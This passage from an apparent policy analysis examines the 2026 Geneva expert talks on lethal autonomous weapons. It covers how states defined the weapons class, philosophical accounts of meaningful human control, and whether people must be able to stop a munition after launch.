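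Brazil's delegate understood the exclusion as a way to leave out "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target that a person has chosen. The Pentagon similarly classes such missiles as semi-autonomous because a human has identified the target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

Under subparagraph (b), a weapon stays in the class even if its users only damage objects or injure people with it. Subparagraph (c) leaves states free to modify the description later and to add or remove types of weapon.

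The ICRC had called the July version of the paragraph workable and warned against reducing its scope, but its delegate worried that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. Pakistan's delegate said that, in practice, people identify groups by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would cancel the sentence before it, and a munition that searches a wide area for a kind of object would no longer be an autonomous weapon. The ICRC, Brazil, Norway, Austria and Switzerland preferred "group of specific targets". The chair kept "specific group of targets", because the other order would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make the mention of a group superfluous.

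On the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, he dealt with the worry in another way, by reading out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it applies to a system based on what the system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose of its design. He said the group had considered proposals to use such criteria and had not adopted them. This ruled out China's proposed test of design and the words "designed to", which Israel and India had favoured.

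The chair also explained that a specific group of targets is one that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the weapon selects what to strike does not count. This gives Pakistan and the ICRC most of what they wanted. It also partly settles the case of the drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The drones are outside the class while they attack those tanks, but inside it if they search the area for any tank. Their sensors may not be able to tell those tanks from others.

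The transcript records no objection to these understandings, but the chair's oral explanation carries less weight than the paragraph itself, and subparagraph (c) lets any state reopen the question. Türkiye's delegate, who spoke next, stressed that the characterisation is descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a fair question given these reservations.

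### The three cases under each definition

| Definition | Ship-defence case | Search case | Approval case |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's five features | Outside: the crew can switch the system off | Outside: the munition attacks only radars and does not learn | Outside: a person intervenes |
| UN description with China's test of design | Outside: built to destroy missiles | Outside: built to destroy radars | Outside |
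| UN description with Russia's test of death | Outside unless somebody dies | Outside unless somebody dies | Probably outside |
| UN description as the chair explained it | Inside | Inside | Probably outside |

In the ship-defence case, the crew cannot have picked out missiles that have not yet appeared on the radar. The crew has chosen a category of target, and the system decides which objects in it to shoot at, so the system falls within the class even though people are watching it. Norway's delegate noted that some states wanted to exclude such guns because they have caused little controversy. Norway thought including them was harmless, since the description prohibits nothing and these guns raise no particular concerns about human control.

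The *search case* also falls under the definition, but a small change in the facts would exclude it. Suppose reconnaissance has photographed one enemy radar and the commander orders the munition to destroy only that radar. A person has now determined the specific target. The munition may still circle for two hours before it finds the radar, and by then an ambulance may have parked next to the radar. Brazil's delegate argued that a weapon that searches for its target for hours or days raises the same problems as an autonomous one. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported the idea and Norway found it promising. The chair did not mention time when he explained the exclusion on 4 September.

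### How an approval can take a weapon out of scope

The *approval case* can fall outside the class in two ways. If the software can only nominate targets, and nothing fires until a person gives the order, the system cannot attack without human intervention and so does not meet the general description. If the machine could carry out the whole attack by itself, and the officer's approval is a setting that somebody could switch off, the system falls outside the class only if the exclusion applies. That depends on whether an officer who approves a nomination after 20 seconds has determined the specific target.

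A government could reasonably answer yes, because the target is a particular building or person and no strike follows unless the officer agrees. But the software found the target, and the officer may only have failed to object. The chair's words "have themselves determined" suggest a stricter test, although he was explaining groups of targets, not approvals. Even Israel's delegate, who wanted a narrower class, described the excluded situation as one in which "a human exercises judgment and selects the target", and an officer whose approval is nominal does neither. The stricter reading is therefore the better one, but paragraph 25 sets no minimum for the time, information or authority a person needs to determine a target.

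The rule's scope also depends on which components count as part of the weapon. Israel wanted to include only "integral" components, because weapons rely on a great deal of outside information. On that view, a target-selection program at headquarters might not be part of the weapon. The French and Russian delegates understood the class to include systems whose components are in different places.

If nominal approval is enough to take a weapon outside the definition, a drone with an approval button that a tired officer presses by reflex perversely escapes the report's requirement of control and human judgement, along with all the measures attached to it. The same drone would fall under the requirement if it struck by itself. The December rolling text called on states to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons, so it would not have covered the officer most exposed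 to that bias. A state that finds the measures burdensome would find it easier to add a button than to comply.

As France's delegate noted, international humanitarian law still applies when a human does the targeting, and the officer must still do everything feasible to verify the target. But the more specific guidance on what human control requires, which the experts had spent three years drafting, would not cover the weapon.

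Cuba's delegate said that choosing a target during planning does not guarantee meaningful control during the attack, and proposed that a weapon be excluded from the definition only if there is meaningful human control and judgement throughout its life cycle. This would close the gap, but it would also put the most disputed phrase in the debate into the definition. Two armies could then disagree even about which weapons the rules cover, and the same drone might be covered one day and not the next, depending on how rushed its operator was.

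Norway's delegate took a simpler approach, which would have kept the class of weapons broad and dealt with the human role in the rules themselves. A person's approval would then be one way of complying with the rules rather than grounds for exempting a weapon from them. The delegate also pointed out that a South African proposal to cover only weapons that can "positively" identify a target would have excluded weapons too crude to do so, although there is more reason to worry about them.

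The December version was closer to this approach. It had no exclusion, so a drone able to strike by itself would still have counted as an autonomous weapon even while an operator approved each attack. But no definition of an autonomous weapon, however broad, will cover software that can only make recommendations. Any rule on how carefully an officer must examine those recommendations therefore has to come from general humanitarian law or from a separate agreement on such software.

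## Control as responsiveness to human reasons: the philosophical account

Under the UN description, an approval button may exempt a drone from the rules even if the person who presses it controls very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to explain what such a person lacks. They argue that people control a weapon if its behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and somebody understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anybody to be present when the weapon fires.

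### From free will to weapons

The account comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has earlier causes, as long as the right kind of process led to the action. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called this kind of process "guidance control" and gave two conditions for it.

Guidance control has two conditions. The first is that the process leading to an action responds to reasons. A person with agoraphobia may see somebody in the street who needs help and recognise a strong reason to go out, but still stay indoors. The phobia overrides the reason, so the person lacks guidance control over staying in. The second condition is that the process is the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose that method. Someone who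 acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes within one mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes that include machines and several people. When a commander launches a munition, the process that leads to the strike includes the sensors, the software, the staff's maps and the order. On this view, handing part of a decision to a machine does not in itself end human responsibility. The account therefore offers little support to campaigners who reject automated killing as such.

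### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition requires a system to be responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose the relevant fact is whether children are at the target. The system tracks this fact if two statements are true:

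- If children were present, the system would register that they were.
- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

The system must also respond to what it detects in the way the relevant people have reason to want, for example by holding its fire. It therefore has to track both the facts and those people's reasons.

A system can perform well in tests without tracking human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A munition could likewise hit every enemy radar in its trials by responding to something those radars happened to share.

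Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using an autonomous system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers reason similarly about a drunk driver, whom they hold responsible for a crash, although the driver was incapable at the time, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

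The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one part, so nobody satisfies the condition.

### Why a button can fail and an unattended weapon might pass

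An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on can fail both conditions. If the operator would press it whether or not children were present, pressing it does not help the system track human reasons. The operator may also have no idea how the software chose the target. Someone else might still satisfy the conditions, but the operator's presence does not satisfy them.

An unattended weapon could in principle do better. The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, because they will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that present procedures are enough. A commander would have to understand, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place,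 and the chance of an enemy tampering with it, and a duty to assess all this does not make a commander able to do so.

Changing a system's surroundings can also help keep it under control. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road with no cyclists. The ICRC's limits on area and on the presence of civilians work similarly, because a munition does not need to recognise civilians where there are none.

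If a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians in order to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. This makes sense for assigning blame, but it means that control in their sense cannot guarantee compliance with IHL, which is what most states in the Geneva debate want control to achieve.

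### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to build from directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a mostly Delft-based group of engineers, designers and philosophers, proposed four properties that a system should have. They illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software, but the properties carry over to weapons:

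- **A moral operating domain.** Designers specify the situations in which the system can work and those in which it ought to work, and the system stays within these boundaries. For a munition, the domain might be open desert with no civilians nearby.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the software have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. This would include the functional understanding of a weapon that Stop Killer Robots asks of its users.
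- **Ability and authority.** People can act on their responsibility because they have the skill, information, time and power to do so.
- **Links to responsible people.** Whoever makes a morally significant decision is aware of their responsibility at the time, and investigators can later trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it.

The third property has a simple structure, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems:

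ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations has authority without the matching ability. This describes the problem with nominal approval more precisely than the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do.

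Engineers can check parts of the list, such as whether a log of decisions exists or whether anyone has written down the operating domain, but these checks don't settle whether a system is under meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard the properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but they set no threshold for how much of each is enough.

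### Control spread across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, thinks the debate focuses too much on the last person in the process. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. An earlier post on the ICRC's blog, which gives Ekelhof's own views, works through an ordinary air strike without autonomous weapons.

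An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives the target's coordinates and description, an estimate of civilian harm and a list of recommended weapons. The pilot flies to the area from which the satellite-guided bomb can reach the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. In these conditions the pilot typically doesn't see the target, and never gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

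If we look only at those last seconds, the pilot resembles Article 36's example of a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication. But intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander had already examined the compound and approved it as a target. Ekelhof calls this *distributed control*. On this view, it would be better to ask how the whole military organisation controls its critical targeting decisions than whether the pilot controls the bomb. The British idea of "measures of control" throughout a weapon's life is similar.

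This is a strong argument against any test that considers only the final operator, since a carefully planned strike could fail it. It is less reassuring about autonomous weapons. The pilot can rely on others because they examined that particular compound. In the search case, the staff can study the area, but nobody has examined the particular radar that the munition will find. Armed forces already work this way, but that does not show that they control their strikes well enough.

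Ekelhof identifies where in an organisation to look for control, while tracking and tracing describe what to look for. The two accounts are largely compatible, but only tracing requires at least one person to combine understanding with responsibility.

### The three test cases

In the *ship-defence case*, the system must respond to the difference between an attacking missile and everything else. Speed and heading may be enough in open sea but not beside a civilian air route. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a British ship's defences in the Falklands war that classed an Argentine Exocet as friendly because allies used the same type. The story's details are doubtful, since they name the Goalkeeper gun, which the Royal Navy fitted only after the war. The example is still useful because it shows that a system can recognise a missile's type without identifying who fired it, which is what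 matters to the crew. A crew trained on the system's limits can satisfy the tracing condition, and Ekelhof's approach would add the people who wrote the target profile and the rules for switching to automatic mode.

In the *search case*, a munition that senses only radar signals does not track whether an ambulance is parked beside its target. The larger process might still track this at launch, if the commander would have cancelled the mission after seeing an ambulance in the reconnaissance pictures. That protection weakens as the search continues. A short search of empty desert could therefore pass, while two hours over a populated valley would probably fail, even with the same munition and an equally well-trained commander.

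The *approval case* is the hardest to judge from the outside. Suppose a nominated target is a civilian. If the officer would notice within 20 seconds and refuse, the officer improves the system's tracking, but if the officer would approve the strike regardless, the system tracks only what the software tracks. How often real operators notice is an empirical question. Ekelhof's approach adds a comparison with the F-16 pilot, who may know even less about the target at the moment of release. The pilot's ignorance is tolerable because other people have vetted the compound, whereas the officer's is not if the 20-second check is the only human examination the target receives.

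### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human and relevant, but it does not rank the people who have them. Suppose the designer has programmed a munition to turn away from any crowd, the commander wants a radar destroyed at once, and the law permits the attack if the expected civilian harm is not excessive. If there is a crowd beside the radar, the munition cannot satisfy both the designer and the commander.

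In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) developed the tracking condition for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They order reasons by closeness to the action. An intention to brake now is "proximal", and a plan to get home safely is more "distal". Under their simple rule, the system acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. For example, if a driver takes the wheel and then fails to slow down for an obstacle, the car takes back control.

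For a weapon, this rule would sensibly put the law above an order given in haste. But a more distal reason is not always more important. Winning control of the air is a more distal aim than sparing children a pilot has just noticed, yet sparing the children should come first. A defender could reply that protecting civilians is also a distal value, but then two distal reasons conflict and the rule does not settle which prevails. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that the choice of reasons is a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

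Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems should track normative reasons, which really count for or against an action, rather than whatever motivates somebody. This would deal with the problem of a commander who wants an unlawful attack. But Veluwenkamp points out that if the reason not to kill children applies equally to everyone, a weapon that responds to it is not responding to the commander's reasons in particular, so tracking no longer helps to identify who is responsible.

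Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the relevant reasons are those people have because of their roles. They write about software agents that act for long periods without step-by-step approval, but the reply suits armed forces particularly well. Everybody has reason to protect civilians, but the law gives those who plan or decide on an attack a specific duty to verify the target.

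Even the right reasons may not determine a single right action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of an officer who must respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation favour different responses, and there is no common unit for weighing them. Judgements of proportionality can raise the same problem, and then there is no single correct answer for a weapon to track.

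Kozlovski mentions one remedy, having the software flag these cases for a person, but a munition without a radio link cannot do this. Many weapons could meet a more modest standard, under which the weapon would have to avoid outcomes that any reasonable commander would reject, and the commander would decide the close cases before launch. This standard would not resolve close cases that arise during the flight.

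According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on generative AI, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also argue that letting users take part does not amount to meaningful human control if the system systematically excludes other people's values and experiences. People living in a munition's search area are an obvious example, because their interests enter the process only through the law and the attacker's conscience.

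### Whether anyone can measure tracking beforehand

Tracking concerns what a system would do if things were different. Testers can try only a sample of those situations and must infer the rest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they do not propose one.

Most attempts at measurement have involved cars. In 2025 Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions to the experiences of 103 Tesla users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that their method locates failures, such as gaps between what drivers expect and what the car does, but does not produce a compliance score.

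George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator and turned three of the four properties into survey questions. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together through forces on the wheel. In the other, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough. Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering. As the researchers had predicted, the more drivers' steering conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood them.

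The researchers also predicted that drivers who reacted quickly would report more control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control. Perhaps confident drivers saw no need to hurry. The result is a reason not to rely on operators' own reports, since people may feel they have control even when they are slow to exercise it. The drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

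Defenders of the account can reply that it is useful even without a score. If a tester finds that the weapon does not respond to a relevant fact, such as an ambulance beside a radar, designers or commanders can address that specific failure before use. The account therefore works better for rejecting weapons, or particular uses of them, than for certifying that people control them.

### Who answers when many people share control

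If planners, lawyers, programmers and a pilot each contribute to a strike, each can blame the others when it goes wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Distributed control describes the situation that produces this problem but does not by itself solve it.

Tracing is a partial answer because it is a condition to meet before the weapon is used, not just a way to find someone to blame. If no individual both understands the weapon and recognises their responsibility for it, the weapon is not under meaningful human control, however many people took part. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also propose recording the relevant decisions so that investigators can reconstruct who contributed what.

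Baum and colleagues go further with what they call strict moral answerability. The person who sets the conditions under which a system acts owes others an explanation of its actions, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. A commander would therefore have to account for a munition's mistaken strike even if every test had gone well. But owing an explanation does not make the commander guilty of a crime, so a court might still have nobody to convict.

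An armed force could also name one officer in advance to answer for each mission. That helps only if the officer has seen the test results and has the power to cancel the mission. Otherwise the officer is a scapegoat, held responsible for more than they had the ability and authority to control.

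## Whether a person must be able to intervene after launch

Almost every delegation in Geneva agrees that nobody has to steer an autonomous weapon continuously, but they disagree about whether somebody must be able to stop or redirect it after launch. This question divides interpretations of human control more sharply than any other. The dispute is about whether indirect control, fixed before launch, can be enough without direct control. An officer named in advance can be held accountable for a munition's mistaken strike even if they had no means of preventing it.

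### The case for real-time supervision

A commander judges an attack on the facts known at launch, and those facts get older while the weapon searches. Suppose that a civilian vehicle pulls up beside the enemy radar once every five hours on average, and then stays. This figure is invented. If *t* hours pass between the judgement and the strike, the chance that a vehicle has arrived in the meantime is:

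1 − e^(−t/5)

For a ship's gun that fires ten seconds after the crew's last look, the chance is about 0.06 per cent. For a munition that strikes after two hours, it is about 33 per cent. If an operator can look at the target one minute before the strike and call it off, the target goes unobserved only for that minute, and the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

The law also continues to apply after launch. Norway's delegate said that the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. A sceptic can reply that the more specific duty to cancel an attack arises only once a problem becomes apparent, which cannot happen if the commander has lost sight of the weapon. But a military could then reduce its duties by monitoring its weapons less, which is hard to reconcile with constant care.

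The last argument is that a commander's judgement after launch has no effect unless someone can still intervene. Forty minutes after launch, a commander might learn from a reconnaissance aircraft that a school bus is beside the radar, and rightly conclude that the strike would now be disproportionate. If nobody can communicate with the munition, the commander cannot stop the strike.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, asks for more than an off switch. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Sharkey distinguishes five levels of human supervisory control:

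1. A person deliberates about a target and then starts the attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey prefers the first level, could accept the second if the person really deliberates, and rejects the other three. The search case is at level five and the ship-defence case is at level four at best. Level four lets a person intervene, but Sharkey objects that a short veto period gives the person no time to doubt. On this view, the power to stop a weapon is necessary but not sufficient.

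Among the states that spoke on 1 September 2026, Sri Lanka came closest to this position. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" because it would let machines attack without active real-time supervision and reduce human control to programming before the mission or remote oversight. The delegate argued that two measures already in the draft, a responsible chain of command and timely deactivation, depend on real-time control.

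That is only partly true. An artillery crew works under a responsible chain of command even though nobody controls the shell in flight, and a timer can deactivate a weapon without a person. But the loophole is real, because "indirect" covers both a commander who confines a munition to ten minutes over empty desert and an engineer who chose a setting years earlier. Nigeria's delegate proposed the narrower remedy of specifying that control, direct or indirect, must remain sufficient for informed human judgement. Sri Lanka itself acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed proposals to bridge the gap.

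### Ireland's sentence

That morning, Ireland had proposed text for paragraph 36. It accepted the Chair's word order, "control and human judgment", and stated that this did not imply constant direct control. However people exercised control, they would have to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use. They would also have to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" "throughout the operation of the system".

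According to the United Nations transcript, the Irish delegate explained that the second condition would prevent one determination before activation from substituting for human judgement indefinitely. The longer a weapon operates, the wider the gap between the judgement and the use of force, and the less the original determination means. For the same reason, Ireland wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements, one of the few items in the text that restricted how long a weapon could keep attacking by itself.

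The sentence does not specify what counts as a capacity. A time limit that the commander sets at launch gives effect to a judgement and stays in force throughout the flight. But Ireland's explanation suggests a stronger reading, which requires some way of acting on a judgement formed after launch. The sentence was meant to go beyond a single early determination, and the time limit is part of that determination.

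Ireland also maintained that state practice already meets this standard. That is convincing for a ship's gun with a crew beside the switch, but not for every weapon in service. Making a separate argument the same morning, China's delegate noted that passively triggered weapons date back to the First World War. The crew that lays an ordinary sea mine usually can't deactivate it when a hospital ship approaches. To meet the standard, armed forces would have to fit a radio link to munitions that lack one or use those munitions differently.

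### Seconds, and the point of no return

Singapore's delegate had two objections. The first was that giving effect to judgements throughout the operation seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. This conflates being able to operate without intervention with being impossible to interrupt. Many air-defence guns have both an automatic mode and an off switch.

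The practical objection, that nobody can intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds, is stronger. If Ireland's sentence required somebody to consider each incoming missile, it would rule out the defence that most states find least troubling. But the crew in Singapore's ship-defence example can still make decisions about the system as a whole, such as switching the gun off before a friendly helicopter takes off. The example is therefore a good argument against requiring a person to review each shot, but not against requiring that someone be able to stop the gun firing.

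Finland's delegate observed that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. The ability to intervene therefore cannot last until impact, but this does not justify letting it end at launch. The munition in the search case reaches the point of no return when it begins its final dive if there is a working link, and at launch if there is none. The designers and the commander decide which of these applies.

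Onboard software, which Finland's delegate also relied on, might abort an attack later than any human could, for example if a bus drives into view during the dive. Such software can apply a judgement somebody made in advance, such as "never strike near a bus". Later human judgement is meant for dangers nobody thought of, which the software can't handle.

Nearly all of the disagreement between Ireland and its critics is about the phrase "throughout the operation of the system", which Finland and Germany both wanted to delete. The German delegate thought the phrase could imply constant oversight and contradict the sentence before it. Without it, however, a commander could claim to have fully given effect to the judgement at launch.

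Norway tried to preserve the requirement by tying it to the law. Its version required people to be able to give effect to their judgements "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". In reply to Singapore, the Norwegian delegate said that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Where the law requires no new judgement, as perhaps in the seconds between detecting a missile and firing at it, people don't need to be able to act on one.

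This is the best answer to Singapore, because it explains why a gun that fires within seconds and a munition that searches for hours should be treated differently. It leaves open when the law requires a new judgement. A commander who sends a munition over a populated valley can foresee that people will move about, so on Norway's reading of constant care the commander needs a way to respond. If the munition spends ten minutes over empty desert, there may be nothing to reassess. Between these extremes, states would still argue about the facts of an attack, but not about whether a person has any role after launch.

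### "Provided they determine"

In den Bosch's own wording put the human decision earlier. In the text he showed on 1 September, people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he intended this as a restriction, under which control, especially indirect control, would be permissible only if humans had determined that compliance was ensured. He had deliberately avoided focusing only on the operational phase, and had avoided words such as "must" and "should". He described the sentence as half of a package, meant to compensate for moving the word "human" away from "control".

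Delegations objected to the clause for opposite reasons. The United States said that existing law does not require a specific determination of legal compliance and that making one is not always possible in practice. Israel thought the clause could require a human decision for each use. Pakistan, Norway, New Zealand and Austria thought it required too little. Austria's delegate said the country could not accept any wording suggesting that a single authorisation beforehand would be enough.

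Both complaints are accurate, because the clause adds a duty only before the attack. Pakistan's delegate said the problem was the word "provided", which could turn a determination from the reason for controlling a weapon into a substitute for controlling it. If refugees enter the valley an hour and a half after the commander's good-faith determination, the paragraph requires nothing further.

The Chair's text can reasonably be defended because it calls for a determination that the use "will comply", which is a strong claim to make about two hours in a populated valley. A commander who takes "will" seriously might be unable to make that determination without a link to the munition, and would then have to shorten the search or call it off. How much protection this gives depends on how confident the forecast has to be, and Canada suggested weakening the requirement to effects that can be "reasonably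 anticipated".

New Zealand proposed a small change, under which people would determine that the use "will be carried out in compliance" with the law. The ICRC shared its concern that compliance should extend to the action itself. The added words connect the forecast to how the attack is carried out, but the sentence would still require only the forecast. Switzerland's delegate went further, wanting the text to make clear that a prior assessment is not enough by itself and that forces must implement the necessary measures before or during use. A strict time limit could satisfy Switzerland, but Ireland's sentence, on its stronger reading, would require more.

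Pakistan's distinction between care (how a person acts) and capacity (what the person can do) helps to sort these proposals. A commander who studies every map and test report before launching a munition that nobody can recall has acted with care but has no capacity after launch. Care is missing when a commander has a good video link but never looks at it. The phrase "provided they determine" requires care at one moment, while Ireland's sentence requires both care and lasting capacity.

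### "To the extent feasible"

The American delegation responded to Ireland's worry about long delays between judgement and effect by proposing an additional measure for paragraph 38. Forces would act "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or would monitor the weapon and intervene in some other way, where the rules on attacks make this necessary. The delegate noted that the experts had already accepted in their 2019 report that the law could call for intervention where feasible.

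Feasibility is an established idea in this area of law. The convention's amended protocol on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Some qualifier of this kind is hard to avoid, because armies could not comply with a duty to do the impossible.

Whether intervention is feasible depends largely on when someone assesses it. If a munition has no radio, calling it back an hour after launch is not feasible, and the American measure requires nothing. But it may have been feasible to buy a munition with a radio, or to choose another weapon that day. India's delegate called deactivation a design feature, which is a good reason to assess feasibility when officials choose the design. The American proposal did not specify when to assess it, so a state could leave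 out the radio link and later cite its absence as the reason nobody intervened.

The delegation also wanted to replace the draft's requirement that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner". Drawing on the mines protocol, it proposed measures, again to the extent feasible, to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose for which someone activated it. That would deal with a munition still circling after the battle, but not with the bus beside the radar, because destroying the radar still serves the original purpose.

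The wordings give different results in the two cases where a weapon attacks by itself. The table assumes the munition in the search case has no radio link.

| Wording | Ship-defence case | Search case |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka: active real-time supervision | Met if watching the system is enough; not met if a person must consider each shot | Not met |
| Ireland: capacity throughout the operation | Met, because the crew can switch the system off | Not met on the stronger reading |
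| Norway: capacity whenever the law calls for a new judgement | Met | Perhaps met for a short search of empty desert; not met over a populated valley |
| Chair: "provided they determine" | Met once the crew has determined that the use will comply | Met at launch, if the commander has determined the same |
| United States: intervention "to the extent feasible" | Met | Met if a link was not feasible, which depends on when one asks |

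### When the radio link fails

A person can intervene after launch only while the weapon stays connected, and in Ukraine both sides constantly jam connections. Russia's V2U drone reportedly keeps finding and striking targets when its connection is jammed. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and completed the mission with the help of AI, following a planned route to a designated target.

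The Ukrainian planners had chosen the kind of aircraft to attack and where to hit it, so the loss of signal mainly removed the chance to call off an attack that people had already specified. The V2U, by contrast, selects its own targets, if the reports are right. But in both cases, a person could stop the drone at take-off and nobody could stop it later, even though the hardware had not changed.

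Türkiye's delegate argued in Geneva that weapons must keep enough autonomy to defend themselves, navigate safely and complete their missions when the enemy interferes with communications. The delegate therefore wanted the rule on changes to a weapon's mission to apply only while the weapon is active in an operation. As an alternative, Türkiye suggested letting a human authorise the later use of a modified system instead of approving every modification beforehand.

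When a drone loses contact, letting it navigate and protect itself is easier to justify than letting it complete its mission. Few people object to a drone that flies home by itself, but one that completes its mission carries on with the attack after the person who could have cancelled it can no longer do so.

Somebody has to decide in advance whether the weapon continues when the link fails or breaks off by returning, landing or destroying itself. In the earlier figures, the chance of a vehicle being beside the radar was about 0.3 per cent with a working link and a last look one minute before the strike. If jamming cuts the link on half of the missions and the munition continues, the average chance rises to about 17 per cent. If the munition breaks off, the chance stays at 0.3 per cent for the strikes that go ahead, but the enemy saves half of its radars by jamming.

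Commanders thus have a strong reason to choose "continue", and it grows stronger as the enemy jams more. A rule that requires only a link at launch would lapse in the conditions in which these armies now fight. To have any effect there, Ireland's sentence would have to require either that the weapon break off when it loses contact or that the commander use it only where losing contact would be acceptable. China's delegate noted that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when disconnected, so the first option is technically possible for at least some weapons. The second is close to Norway's position.

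Armies that face jamming have alternatives to autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect and which keeps an operator in contact until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it would not suit a munition that must circle for two hours over 400 square kilometres. But its wide use weakens any general claim that intervention is no longer feasible on a jammed battlefield. Under the American wording, a state would at least need to explain why a cable, a different weapon or a shorter search would not have worked.

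### What the experts adopted

The report of 4 September 2026 kept the Chair's word order, "control and human judgment". Presenting it a few days later, In den Bosch described a requirement for such control and judgment, a specification of how people exercise them, and a set of related measures, according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also records the requirement.

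Neither account quotes the specification, and both the Irish sentence and the Chair's would fit In den Bosch's description. But neither account mentions a capacity to act after launch, which Human Rights Watch would have had good reason to include in its list of the report's gains. The experts therefore probably adopted something nearer to the Chair's version, with no clear duty to keep the ability to intervene after launch.

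Türkiye joined the consensus after stating for the record, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. That statement is compatible even with Ireland's wording, which contained the same assurance. Austria also joined the consensus, three days after saying it could not accept a text under which one authorisation beforehand would be enough.

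## Whether a person's approval amounts to control: evidence from operations and experiments

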